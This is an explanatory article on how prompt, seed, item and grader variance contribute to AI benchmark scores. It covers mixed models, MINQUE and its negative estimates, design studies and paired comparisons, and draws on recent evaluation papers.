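# Separating prompt, seed and grader variance in AI benchmark scores with MINQUE, and the problem of negative estimates

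## What changes when a benchmark is run again

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. A model's score is usually its average over the set, and developers, customers and regulators use these averages to compare models. But the score often changes when the same benchmark is run again on the same model. The questions may differ, or the wording of the prompt, the random choices the model makes while answering, or the grader's judgment. Statisticians use a mixed model to measure how much each of these contributes. It gives each source of noise its own variance, called a variance component. One way to estimate these components is MINQUE (minimum norm quadratic unbiased estimation), which C. R. Rao published from 1970 on. Its estimates are right on average, but some can be negative, which is impossible for a variance. This raises the question of whether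 to use MINQUE to calculate error bars for benchmark scores.

For Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*, testers ran gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Its average score ranged from 74% to 80% as they changed the prompt and the temperature (the setting that controls how random the model's sampling is). Scores under one unchanged implementation varied over a similar range, so the spread may not be a prompt effect. With only 198 questions, the testers could not call the differences statistically significant.

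Rerunning a benchmark can by itself produce a spread of that kind. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the model Qwen3-32B ten times on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, with identical settings and a temperature of zero, which in theory makes the output repeatable. With one of their two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions), the model solved 19.8% of the tasks on its worst run and 25.2% on its best. Variation was smaller in *Jais 3* (2026), which covers a family of Arabic-centric models. Almost 90% of its results varied by less than one point across three runs.

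### Items, prompt variants, seeds and graders

An *item* is one benchmark question or task. The 198 items of GPQA-Diamond could have been 198 others just as good, on which the model would have scored a little differently. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes this precise by treating the questions as random draws from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population".

A *prompt variant* is one of several wordings or formats that pose the same item. Epoch AI compared four popular code libraries and found four different templates for the same GPQA-Diamond questions. Not every rewording qualifies. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires that variants keep the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring mode the same, and on those grounds threw out a variant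 that forgot to ask for a letter as the answer. (For agents, Messing counts different scaffolds as different prompt variants. Other researchers give scaffolds a variance component of their own.)

A *seed* is one independent sample of the model's answer to the same item under the same prompt variant. The name comes from the number that starts a random number generator, but floating-point rounding and the way a server batches requests also change answers. This is why Bjarnason and colleagues still saw scores vary at temperature zero.

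A *grader* is the person, model or program that scores an answer. A program that compares a letter with an answer key adds almost no noise, but a language model that rates free-form answers can add a lot. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports that differences in leniency between language-model graders made up over 94% of the variance of one benchmark's score under its default design.

*Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, names the same four mechanisms and adds that telling them apart is useful because each needs a different fix. For example, writing more items does not resolve disagreement between graders.

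### Taking one score apart

Suppose an evaluator has N items and V prompt variants and poses every item under every variant. Each item-variant pair is a cell. The evaluator draws K seeds in each cell, and each of J graders scores every answer, which makes N × V × K × J scores in all. The score on item i, under variant v, for seed k, from grader j, is then

yᵢᵥₖⱼ = μ + aᵢ + pᵥ + (ap)ᵢᵥ + sᵢᵥₖ + gⱼ + eᵢᵥₖⱼ

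where μ is the mean over everything the evaluator might have drawn and the other terms are deviations from it, each with an average of zero.

| Term | What it stands for | Variance component |
|---|---|---|
| aᵢ | how much easier or harder item i is than the average item | σ²(I) |
| pᵥ | how much variant v raises or lowers scores across all items | σ²(P) |
| (ap)ᵢᵥ | how much variant v helps or hurts on item i in particular | σ²(IP) |
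| sᵢᵥₖ | the luck of this one sampled answer | σ²(S) |
| gⱼ | how lenient or strict grader j is in general | σ²(G) |
| eᵢᵥₖⱼ | what is left: grader j's reaction to this one answer | σ²(E) |

Suppose a model averages 60 out of 100. One of its answers might earn 81 because the item is easy (+15), the prompt variant is slightly bad for the model overall (−2) but suits this item (+4), the sample was lucky (+6), and the grader is strict (−3) but scored this answer a little more generously than usual (+1). An evaluator can't observe these six effects separately but can estimate, given enough scores, how much each kind of effect varies. A *variance component* is the variance that one source, or one combination of sources, contributes to a single score. Because the effects are independent, the components add up to the total variance of a score.

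Each instance of a source is a *level*, so an evaluation with five prompt variants has five levels of prompt. The term (ap)ᵢᵥ is an *interaction*, the part of a score that depends on a combination of levels and can't be explained by each level separately. If a terse template lowers the model's score by two points on every item, that is a prompt effect. If it lowers scores by ten points on long word problems but raises them somewhat on other items, the differences from its average effect are interaction. Graders can also interact with items and prompts. Messing's fuller model has separate terms for these interactions, while the equation above includes them in the remainder.

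Items and prompt variants are *crossed* in this design because every item is run with every variant. Seeds are *nested* in cells, so the third sample for item 17 under variant 2 is unrelated to the third sample in any other cell. In a pooled leaderboard, tasks are also nested, since each belongs to a single benchmark, but models can be crossed with all the benchmarks.

A *random effect* has levels that stand for a wider population, and a *fixed effect* has levels that are themselves the subject. Messing treats items and prompt variants as random, and temperature and models as fixed. The fixed models include judges, on the grounds that evaluators usually pick a judge on purpose. Andrew Gelman's *Analysis of variance* (2005) sets out five incompatible definitions of "fixed" and "random" that statisticians use. Under the definition given here, an effect can change from fixed to random when the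 evaluator's question changes, even if the data don't. Three language models are fixed if a company will go on using them as its only graders, but random if they are a sample of the judges somebody might reasonably use, which is how the equation above treats them. The choice affects how often intervals cover the true value. Messing's intervals allow for new judges, and in simulations where the target was a fixed panel, they covered the true value 99 to 100% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

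(A right-or-wrong item gives scores of 0 and 1 only, and a sum of effects can stray outside that range. Some researchers therefore put the effects on the log-odds of a correct answer. The bookkeeping below is easiest on the score scale.)

### What averaging can and cannot shrink

Now average all the scores. The item part of the average is the mean of N independent item effects, and the mean of N independent draws has a variance N times smaller than one draw, so this part contributes σ²(I)/N. Each item effect turns up V × K × J times in the data, but always with the same value, so adding prompts, seeds or graders does nothing to it. The same reasoning, applied to each term in turn, gives the variance of the mean score:

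Var(ȳ) = σ²(I)/N + σ²(P)/V + σ²(IP)/(NV) + σ²(S)/(NVK) + σ²(G)/J + σ²(E)/(NVKJ)

The square root of the mean score's variance is its *standard error*, the standard deviation the mean score would show if the evaluator repeated the whole evaluation many times, each time with new items, prompts, seeds and graders.

In the variance of an average score, each component is divided by the number of distinct draws of that component in the average. The prompt variance σ²(P) and the grader variance σ²(G) are therefore not divided by N, the number of items. With one prompt and one grader, the score's variance includes both in full, whether the benchmark has a hundred items or a million.

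When a program checks answers against a key, the grader terms vanish and the formula becomes short enough to remember:

Var(ȳ) = σ²(I)/N + σ²(P)/V + σ²(R)/(NV)

Here σ²(R) is the remaining variance, σ²(IP) + σ²(S)/K. With a single seed per cell, the evaluator cannot split it, because a low score could come from a poor match between item and prompt or from an unlucky sample. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, proves a general version that also covers tables with missing entries, and shows how large the error can be when an analyst treats all the scores as independent. In Owen's Netflix ratings, where the same customers and films recur, the independent-scores calculation understates the customers' contribution to the variance by a factor of about 646 and the films' by a factor of about 56,200. In a full table of items and prompts, it understates the item part by a factor of V and the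 prompt part by a factor of N.

In a hypothetical example, a model is run with one seed per cell and scores about 60%. The variance components, in squared percentage points, are 1,500 for items, 4 for prompts (so a typical prompt variant shifts the average by two points) and 900 for the remainder.

| Items | Prompt variants | Standard error, in points | Standard error if all scores were independent |
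|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| 200 | 5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

A prompt variance of 4 is tiny next to 1,500, and it hardly matters at 200 items. At 20,000 items, though, it accounts for nearly all the error, and the calculation that treats scores as independent gives an error bar about six times too short. Applying the formula to numbers of items and prompts that nobody has run yet is called a *design study*.

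Messing found the same pattern in real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. When 95% intervals were computed from one judge and one prompt, they had reasonable coverage with 100 matches. With 2,000 matches, they contained the true value only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the average for that judge and prompt.

Adding tasks also cannot remove all the error from a ranking. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied leaderboards of AI agents, where the scaffold has the same role as the prompt above. A scaffold can change the order of the models only if it helps some more than others. Hardy and colleagues prove that this model-by-scaffold variance, divided by the number of scaffolds, remains even when the number of tasks goes to infinity. On the benchmarks they analyzed, which mostly had two scaffolds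 each, infinitely many extra tasks would have raised the reliability of the model ranking (a figure between 0 and 1) by at most 0.097.

The floor exists partly because prompts are crossed with items, so every item uses the same prompt variants. If the evaluator wrote new variants for each item, so that prompts were nested in items, the average would contain N × V different prompt effects, and adding items would reduce the prompt variance too. But the scores could no longer separate a prompt's general effect from its interaction with an item.

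### Accuracy on these questions, or on questions like them

The terms that belong in the error bar depend on what the score is meant to describe. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two targets in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on all potential questions similar to those.

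For generalized accuracy, σ²(I)/N counts as error, because other items would have given another average. For benchmark accuracy the N items are the entire population of interest, so the item effect is fixed and σ²(I)/N drops out. Seed variance counts as error for both. Prompt variance needs a decision of its own, since an evaluator may care about one official prompt or about any reasonable wording. Take the 200 items and single prompt from the invented example, and split the remainder of 900 into 100 for the item-by-prompt interaction and 800 for seeds. The same 200 answers then have four different standard errors:

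| | Any reasonable prompt | This prompt only |
|---|---|---|
| Questions like these | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| These 200 questions | 2.9 | 2.0 |

The 2.0 is seed noise alone, the square root of σ²(S)/(NK). The 3.5 includes both the item variance and the item-by-prompt interaction, because with the prompt fixed, the interaction is part of how hard each item is. The usual formula, the standard deviation of the item scores divided by √N, also gives 3.5. NIST's *New Report*, which announces the publication, describes that formula as valid for generalized accuracy but says its intervals are too wide for benchmark accuracy, which fits the right-hand column. In the left-hand column, the formula gives too narrow an interval for generalized accuracy, because one prompt can't show how much prompts differ.

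Most people want a benchmark to measure generalized accuracy, so the choice of questions has to count as noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, mentions exceptions where the goal is to solve those particular questions, such as a driving test whose questions are public, or famous open problems. Wang also gives an example of how rerunning a benchmark misses this noise. Two models answer 100 true-or-false questions with no randomness, and on every rerun one gets 50 right and the other 52. But on a new set of 100 questions, the number of correct answers from a model with even odds on each has a standard deviation of 5, so the two-question lead is very weak evidence that the second model is more accurate.

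Published error bars are often calculated from reruns. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that read images and video, reports standard deviations below half a point over three seeds and explicitly warns against using them to judge whether two models differ. On the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the intervals include only the variance from repeated trials of those tasks, and they don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. When Messing recomputed the intervals to include variance from tasks and scaffolds, all 16 pairs overlapped.

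## Item variance and seed variance

An evaluator deciding whether to add items or rerun the existing ones needs to know how much of the score variance comes from items and how much from seeds. The simplest case has only these two components, because it uses one model, one prompt variant and a program that marks every answer right (1) or wrong (0).

Let p be the probability that the model gets a particular item right on a new seed. The *law of total variance* splits the variance of a score into two parts: how much the expected score differs between items, and how much scores vary on average within an item. The expected score on an item is p, and a score that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p). So

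Var(score) = Var(p) + average of p(1 − p)

The first part is the item variance and the second is the seed variance. Items that the model always or never solves add nothing to the seed variance, and an item that it solves half the time adds the most. Since Var(p) is the average of p² minus p̄², where p̄ is the model's average accuracy, the p² terms cancel and the total is always p̄(1 − p̄). At 60% accuracy that is 0.24, or 2,400 squared percentage points, however the items differ. But the split can be anything:

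| Success probabilities | Item variance | Seed variance | Total | Items right on both of two seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on every item | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 36% |
| 1 on half the items, 0.2 on the other half | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 52% |
| 1 on 60% of the items, 0 on the rest | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 | 60% |

(The middle row has the same components as the earlier invented example with its prompt fixed, 1,600 for items and 800 for seeds.)

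With one seed per item, these three benchmarks produce data with the same distribution, because on each of them a randomly drawn item scores 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, independently of the other items. No statistic can therefore separate item variance from seed variance, no matter how many items there are. A second seed per item makes it possible to separate them. The share of items that the model gets right both times estimates the average of p², and subtracting p̄² leaves the item variance. In the middle row this is 0.52 − 0.36 = 0.16.

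### Subtracting the leftover seed noise

Wang gives estimators for any number of seeds K from two up. (The paper's names for the two components are data variance and prediction variance.) The natural first step is to average each item's K scores and take the variance of these averages across items. This is too large to be the item variance, because each average still contains some of the luck of its K answers:

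Var(item averages) = σ²(I) + σ²(S)/K

The excess σ²(S)/K has to come off, and for that the evaluator needs the seed variance, which shows up as disagreement between seeds on the same item. For each item, take the average squared deviation of its K scores from their own mean, then average this over all items and call the result w. The scores of an item lie a little closer to their own mean than to the true p, so w is too small by a factor of (K − 1)/K. It follows that b = w/(K − 1) is an estimate of σ²(S)/K, the amount to subtract:

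estimated item variance = Var(item averages) − b

estimated seed variance = w + b

The correction subtracts b from the item component and adds it to the seed component, so the total doesn't change. In the middle row of the table, with five seeds, the item averages have an expected variance of about 0.176 and w is about 0.064. That makes b equal to 0.016, so the estimates are 0.16 for item variance and 0.08 for seed variance, as they should be.

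Adding items doesn't remove the excess, since every item's average is inflated in the same way. Wang also divides by N instead of N − 1 when taking the variance across items, which makes the item estimate very slightly low, but this much smaller bias shrinks as items are added. In tests, correcting for N always increased the error, so the paper recommends against it.

Evaluators often estimate seed noise in a cruder way, by running the whole benchmark a few times and taking the variance of the totals. In theory this measures the same thing, the seed variance divided by N. But when Wang simulated 100 coin-flip items with five runs each, the estimate from the five totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from disagreement within items. Five totals allow only four independent comparisons, while 100 items allow four each. So a standard deviation over three or five runs is a poor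 guide even to seed noise, and an evaluator who has kept the item-level scores from those runs can do far better for free. (The within-item calculation assumes that luck on one item is unrelated to luck on another. This holds for sampling seeds but not for the seeds used in training, because retraining a model can change many answers together.)

### Comparing two models on the same items

Forgetting to subtract b may not matter much for a single model. In the example above, it would have made the item variance 10% too high. It matters far more when comparing two models to see which is better.

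If models A and B answer the same items, the evaluator can take the difference between their scores on each item and analyze those differences. This is a *paired comparison*. An item that is hard for both models pulls both scores down, and the difference is unaffected. The seeds of the two models are independent, though, so their luck doesn't cancel:

Var(A − B) = Var(p_A − p_B) + average of p_A(1 − p_A) + average of p_B(1 − p_B)

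Suppose A is the model from the middle row, with success probabilities of 1 and 0.2 on the two halves of the benchmark, and B has 0.9 and 0.4. If the models took separate tests, their item variances would add up to 0.2225. On the same items, the item variance of the difference is only 0.0225, because B minus A is −0.1 on one half and +0.2 on the other. The seed variance of the difference is 0.245 either way. With five seeds, seed noise would add 0.049 to the variance of the item averages, and an evaluator who didn't subtract it would get an item variance more than three times the true value.

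Wang tested the correction on real answers to MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Two models had each answered every problem 1,000 times, and Wang treated the variances calculated from all those answers as the true values. Without the correction, estimates of the item variance from five seeds had a relative error of about 70%, even with 2,000 questions (resampled from the 500). The formula predicts roughly 80%, because the seed standard error on MATH500 is around twice the item standard error. The seed variance is therefore about four times the item variance, and the uncorrected estimate includes a fifth of it. With the correction, the error fell to an acceptable level and kept shrinking as questions were added.

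Wang found that seed noise usually exceeds item noise across many benchmarks and pairs of models. This is likely because current language models learn from similar data by similar methods, so two models with about the same overall accuracy tend to do badly on the same questions. With one answer per item, the total variance of the difference between two similar models' scores is predictably close to p̄(1 − p̄), the variance of one model's score by itself.

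A simple model of item difficulty explains this. Suppose success probabilities follow a U-shaped Beta distribution with parameters p̄ and 1 − p̄, so that most items are either easy or hard. Half of p̄(1 − p̄) is then item variance and half is seed variance. If two models have the same success probability on every item, the item variance cancels out of their difference and their seed variances add up to p̄(1 − p̄). The rule fails on multiple-choice tests when the models are close to guessing, because every item then has nearly the same success probability, as in the first row of the table. The variance of the difference is then closer to twice p̄(1 − p̄).

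Item and seed variance affect how small a difference an evaluator can detect. HumanEval has 164 programming problems. For two models with about 50% accuracy and one answer per problem, Wang calculates that an unpaired comparison needs a gap of about 12 points to be significant at the 5% level. Either pairing or averaging over many seeds reduces this to about 8 points. Doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4, because pairing removes most of the item noise and averaging removes the seed noise. But averaging can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. With enough seeds, an evaluator can reliably separate a model that has a 60% chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly from one that has a 61% chance, even though a majority vote over many answers would bring both to 100%.

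The item variance can be very small compared with the seed variance. Wang used SWE-Bench-Verified to compare two training runs that had started from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a model in training). The item standard error of the difference was only about a sixth of the seed standard error, so the item variance was about 1/36 of the seed variance. Averaging 36 seeds would cut the standard error of the difference to about a quarter of its single-seed value. Averaging the scores of just five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

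An evaluator who estimates item variance this way subtracts one large number from another to get a small remainder. If the item variance is 1 and the seed variance is 36, then with five seeds the item averages have a variance of 8.2, of which 7.2 comes from the seeds and must be subtracted. If the first number is estimated a little too low by chance, or the second a little too high, the remainder is negative. Wang doesn't say what to do then, although the item standard error is the square root of this remainder and a negative number has no real square root. When an evaluator compares a model with itself, however, the true item variance of the difference is exactly zero, so Wang sets it to zero from the start and uses twice the seed variance as the total.

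### How much reruns can buy for one model

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found nearly the opposite balance. They ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode, with two prompts and five seeds each, and had the site's own judge mark every program. They estimated the components for each model separately, with essentially the same subtraction as Wang's. Their summary figure is the *intraclass correlation*, the item variance as a share of item plus seed variance. Under the more detailed prompt it ran from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. (These figures cover 14 of the models. The other two had decoding settings or output limits that didn't match the rest.)

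Reruns can remove only the seed part of the variance. They can therefore divide the variance of a single-run score by at most 1 + σ²(S)/σ²(I), the reciprocal of the intraclass correlation. The last two rows below follow from the standard-error ratios that Wang reports.

| What the evaluator is estimating | Item share | Seed share | Most that reruns can divide the variance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of one model, median (Zhou and colleagues) | 74% | 26% | 1.34 |
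| Score of one model, noisiest seeds (Zhou and colleagues) | 59% | 41% | 1.71 |
| Difference between two models on MATH500 (Wang) | about 20% | about 80% | about 5 |
| Difference between two training runs on SWE-Bench-Verified (Wang) | about 3% | about 97% | about 37 |

Unlimited reruns would narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model in Zhou and colleagues and by 23% for the noisiest. Pooling the 495 runs (five for each of 99 problems) as though they were independent gives an interval about half as wide as it should be for generalizing to similar problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for performance on these 99 problems alone. With intervals that account for the grouping of runs by problem, 12 of the 15 neighboring pairs on the leaderboard could not be reliably ranked, even in paired comparisons.

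The best number of seeds also depends on what a new item costs. For a fixed budget, Zhou and colleagues derive

K = √( σ²(S)/σ²(I) × cost of a new item / cost of one answer )

On their benchmark the variance ratio is around 0.3, so five seeds are the best choice only if a new item costs about 70 to 90 times as much as an answer. For the SWE-Bench-Verified training runs the ratio is about 36, and the same formula gives six seeds even when a new item costs no more than one extra answer from each model. Evaluators should therefore usually spend money on items if they want to publish one model's score, but often on seeds if they want to know whether a change in training helped.

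Much of the disagreement between the two papers thus comes from measuring different things. A single model's score includes the full spread of difficulty between items, which a paired comparison mostly cancels. But the LeetCode problems also split more sharply into easy and hard than Wang's Beta curve assumes. That curve implies an intraclass correlation of 0.5 for a single model, below all 14 values that Zhou and colleagues measured under the detailed prompt. On average, their models passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. Most of the problems therefore fit Stanford AIMS Lab's description of right-or-wrong items, which it says most models answer deterministically, usually with minimal seed noise. The remaining problems still made seed variance a quarter of the total for the median model.

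Temperature accounts for some of the gap too. Zhou and colleagues set it to 0.3 where they could, and they warn that their limits on reruns may not hold at the 0.6 to 1.0 common in other work on code. Wang measured its effect on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. In the difference between two models, item noise was larger than seed noise at a temperature of 0.2 and smaller at 0.8, while the total noise hardly changed. OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the two models left out of the pooled LeetCode figures, also fits this pattern. It doesn't let users set the temperature, and under the shorter of the two prompts its seed variance was slightly larger than its item variance.

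Negative estimates were hardly a problem on the LeetCode data, because the item variance was so large. Zhou and colleagues replace any negative estimate with zero, but they never had to in the full data. When they repeated the analysis on random subsets of 30 problems, the estimate was zero or less in 0.6% of draws.

### When seed noise goes by another name

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) tested ten reasoning strategies (ways of prompting a model to search, reflect or vote before it answers) on one small model, and twelve models with plain prompts, on six benchmarks. Each combination ran 30 times, mostly at a temperature of 0.7. The paper divides the variance of the item-level scores among benchmarks, systems, items, repeats and the number of tokens used. "Repeat effects" accounted for 1.2% of the variance for the strategies and 0.6% for the models, which seems to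 make seeds irrelevant.

A repeat effect in this analysis is a shift of a whole run, such as run 7 scoring slightly higher than usual across a benchmark. The luck of a single answer on a single item seems to belong to the residual, which was 24.8% for the strategies and 26.7% for the models, so most of what this report calls seed variance is there. The small repeat effect is about what we would expect if seeds act independently on each item, since good and bad luck then nearly cancel over a run. The six test sets have between 50 and 109 items, so independent luck accounting for a quarter of the variance would by itself give run averages a variance of 0.2 to 0.5% of the total. The repeat effect for models, 0.6%, is close to this. The 1.2% for strategies is higher and may include something that shifts whole runs.

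The residual share is very similar to the 26% seed share of the median model on LeetCode, but the two percentages have different denominators. The total variance in Potatmitis and colleagues also includes differences between benchmarks and between systems, and the residual would be a larger share of the total without them. The residual may also include grading noise, because a language model marks the answers on one of the six benchmarks.

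Potatmitis and colleagues seem to contradict the CRUXEval result on temperature. They tried three strategies on three benchmarks at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7, and found that run totals were about as spread out at 0 as at 0.7. These strategies make many calls to the model and have random steps of their own, which a lower temperature doesn't remove. The spread of run totals is also the insensitive measure from the coin-flip simulation, so a moderate drop in seed variance could easily have gone undetected. Using a larger model from the same family did narrow the spread. So did replacing the model's own scoring of its intermediate steps with an exact check on a number puzzle called Game of 24.

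## Prompt variance and grader variance

The subtraction that separates item variance from seed variance doesn't reveal effects shared by all the scores. If an evaluator uses one prompt for every item and one model to grade every answer, a clumsy prompt or a lenient grader shifts all the scores but leaves the item and seed variance estimates unchanged. To measure prompt and grader variance, the evaluator needs several prompts and several graders. Which components the evaluator can then separate depends on what they repeat.

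A grader can be strict with every answer (a main effect). It can also be stricter than other graders on certain items (an interaction with items), or give the same answer a 7 and then an 8 (noise on repetition). Similarly, a prompt can shift scores on all items or only on some, and scores can vary when the same prompt is rerun with a different seed (seed noise).

### What the evaluator has to repeat

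| Component | Data that identify it | What it merges with otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt main effect, σ²(P) | Several variants on the same items | The model's average score |
| Item-by-prompt interaction, σ²(IP) | Several variants on the same items, with two or more seeds per cell | Seed noise |
| Seed noise, σ²(S) | Two or more answers per cell, each graded more than once | Grader noise |
| Grader main effect, σ²(G) | Several graders on the same answers | The model's average score |
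| Item-by-grader interaction | Several graders, each scoring two or more answers to every item | A grader's reaction to one particular answer |
| A grader's repeat noise | The same grader scoring the same answer twice | A grader's settled opinion of that answer |

To see why seed noise needs a second grade, take a single prompt variant. The score that grader j gives to answer k on item i is then

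yᵢₖⱼ = μ + aᵢ + sᵢₖ + gⱼ + eᵢₖⱼ

If each answer gets only one grade, the evaluator sees every sᵢₖ added to its own eᵢₖⱼ, and so can estimate σ²(S) + σ²(E) but not each variance separately. If two graders score every answer, their grades for the same answer share the item effect and the seed effect, so the covariance of these grades (how strongly they vary together) is σ²(I) + σ²(S). Their grades for different answers to the same item share only the item effect, so the covariance is σ²(I). Subtracting the second covariance from the first gives σ²(S).

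The split matters for the budget because regrading old answers is often cheap but reduces only σ²(E), while new answers reduce both components. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), on how many items an LLM-judged benchmark needs, similarly notes that in a table of systems, items and judges with one run per cell, the three-way interaction merges with the residual, so the design "cannot compute its own noise floor".

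A language model used as a judge also has its own prompt and seeds, and repeating the grading under the same prompt can miss the variance that comes from the prompt's wording. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a judge scored 20 responses twice under the same instructions and gave the same scores both times. The reliability coefficient was 1.000, but a very poor judge that repeated its scores would have received the same coefficient. Changing the wording of the rubric is more informative. In simulations of a judge that is deterministic once its rubric is fixed, three phrasings were enough to recover the phrasing variance on average, though any single estimate was imprecise.

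The largest study of this kind, *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), crossed 40 items with 48 judge prompts and both answer orders, and repeated each call four times. The repeats made it possible to subtract the judge's own sampling noise from the differences between prompts. After this subtraction, the prompt effect was still clearly above zero for both judges tested.

### Which prompt variants belong together

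A variance component describes a population, so an evaluator who reports prompt variance has to say which prompts the population includes, because the choice can greatly change the result. Messing tested a framework called *total evaluation error*, in which the evaluator estimates the components from a factorial pilot and then uses a design study to decide what to add. One of several tests used 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, with four prompt variants, three models, three temperatures and eight repeats. All terms involving prompts together made up 2.7% of the variance of the mean score.

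That excludes a fifth variant, which by mistake did not ask for a letter. Many answers to it ran on until they were cut off. If Messing had kept it and marked those answers wrong, the prompt terms would have made up about 70%.

A rough calculation shows how one variant can do this. Suppose four variants give a model the same average and a fifth scores 20 points lower. The sample variance of the five averages is 20²/5, or 80 squared points. Dividing by the five variants gives a prompt contribution of 16 to the variance of the mean. With the item variance of 1,500 from the earlier invented example, 200 items contribute only 7.5. One missing instruction has therefore raised the prompt share of the total from zero to about two thirds.

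Both percentages are valid, but the 2.7% is the better measure of how much the choice between sensible wordings matters. The 70% mostly measures how often answers get cut off, which an evaluator can fix with one sentence in the prompt. It would be relevant to somebody who expects users to write careless templates and a pipeline to score the answers as they come back.

Prompt variants count as draws from one population if they are *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing any scores, the evaluator has no reason to expect one to do better than another. The fifth variant fails this test, since anyone who reads it can predict that it will do worse. The evaluator should apply the test before looking at the scores, because dropping variants afterwards for scoring badly amounts to choosing the size of the prompt variance.

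The pool can also be too narrow. Many evaluators ask a language model to paraphrase the original prompt, and the paraphrases may resemble each other more than prompts written by different people would. An earlier version of Messing's paper, from April 2026, warns that this makes estimates of prompt variance too low and suggests including the benchmark's original prompt among the variants.

*Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) gives another example of a variance component that depends mainly on one level, in this case English. Language models answered questions about 20 brands in eight languages, and a classifier scored the sentiment of the 12,933 answers. In a crossed linear mixed model, the language of the question accounted for 26.49% of the fitted variance, but only 5.07% when English was excluded. The total fitted variance also fell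 by 65%, so the language component itself shrank by about 93%.

English had 591 negative scores among 1,620 answers, while the other seven languages together had 77 among 11,313. This difference may have little to do with the answers, because the classifier may detect negative sentiment better in English, the only one of the eight languages in its documented sentiment training data. The apparent prompt effect could then be an interaction between prompt and grader, and separating the two requires more than one grader.

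### Half of the variance, or almost none

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, attribute a much larger share of the variance to prompts than Messing's 2.7%. They changed the questions in eight common benchmarks in ways that keep their meaning, such as typos, extra spaces, stray quotation marks, added personas and paraphrases. For each model and benchmark, this gives a table of right and wrong answers, with a row for every item and a column for every change. They use the law of total variance to split the table's variance and treat the part within items as the prompt component. It made up roughly half of the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

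Romanou and colleagues point out that this component is an upper bound, because they ran each prompt only once. In the notation used here, the variance within an item is σ²(P) + σ²(IP) + σ²(S), and one run per cell can't separate σ²(S) from the other two terms. On the LeetCode problems of Zhou and colleagues, seed noise made up 26% of the variance for the median model with the prompt held constant. The bound is probably tighter for Claude Opus 4.5, which ran at temperature zero and mostly had to produce a single letter.

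The main effect can only be a small part of the prompt component's half of the variance. If a model's averages under all the prompt changes lie within 8 points of each other, their variance is at most 16 squared points, the square of half the range. Even with a range of 20 points, it is at most 100. The total variance for a model with 70% accuracy is 2,100. For Llama 3.3 70B, one of the open-weight models, the worst word-level change lowered the score by an average of 7.5 points over six multiple-choice benchmarks, and the worst paraphrase lowered it by 0.9. So nearly all of the prompt component must come from individual items that flip between right and wrong while the average changes little.

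Flips on individual items largely cancel out over a benchmark, because the average divides σ²(IP) and σ²(S) by the number of items. This is why the two studies don't contradict each other, even though both tested MMLU and Romanou and colleagues found that more than half of the variance there was within items. They divided up the variance of a single answer, and Messing divided up the variance of the mean. (The models and the prompt changes also differed, so the figures wouldn't match exactly in any case.)

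Typos and paraphrases probably shouldn't share a variance component. For Claude Opus 4.5, the worst word-level change lowered the score by 6.5 points and the worst paraphrase by 0.4, and few people would have expected typos to raise scores. The type of change is better treated as a fixed effect, with the particular typo or wording random within its type. Romanou and colleagues give two possible reasons why the paraphrases had so little effect. Models may be robust to rewording, or GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, may have turned the questions into more standard language that is easier for other models.

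Prompt changes can also affect rankings. In *Brittlebench*, a single change altered the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Some of these reversals are probably chance flips between models with nearly equal scores, which a single run can't rule out. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where scaffolds take the place of prompts, Messing used cells with matching settings to estimate the model-by-scaffold interaction separately. Its standard deviation was 3.5 points, large compared with the gaps between neighboring models on many leaderboards.

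### One judge's share of a benchmark score

*CyclicJudge* gives the most detailed breakdown of grader variance for a benchmark. Three models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.2) each answered the 80 two-turn questions of MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, ten times. Five judges (the same three models plus Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) scored every conversation from 1 to 10. Each tested model received 4,000 scores, with one prompt throughout.

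The components come from *mean squares*, which are sums of squared deviations divided by their degrees of freedom (the number of deviations that can vary independently). With K seeds per item and J judges, the expected values are:

| Mean square | What varies | Expected value | For Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Item averages | σ²(E) + J σ²(S) + KJ σ²(I) | 79.3 |
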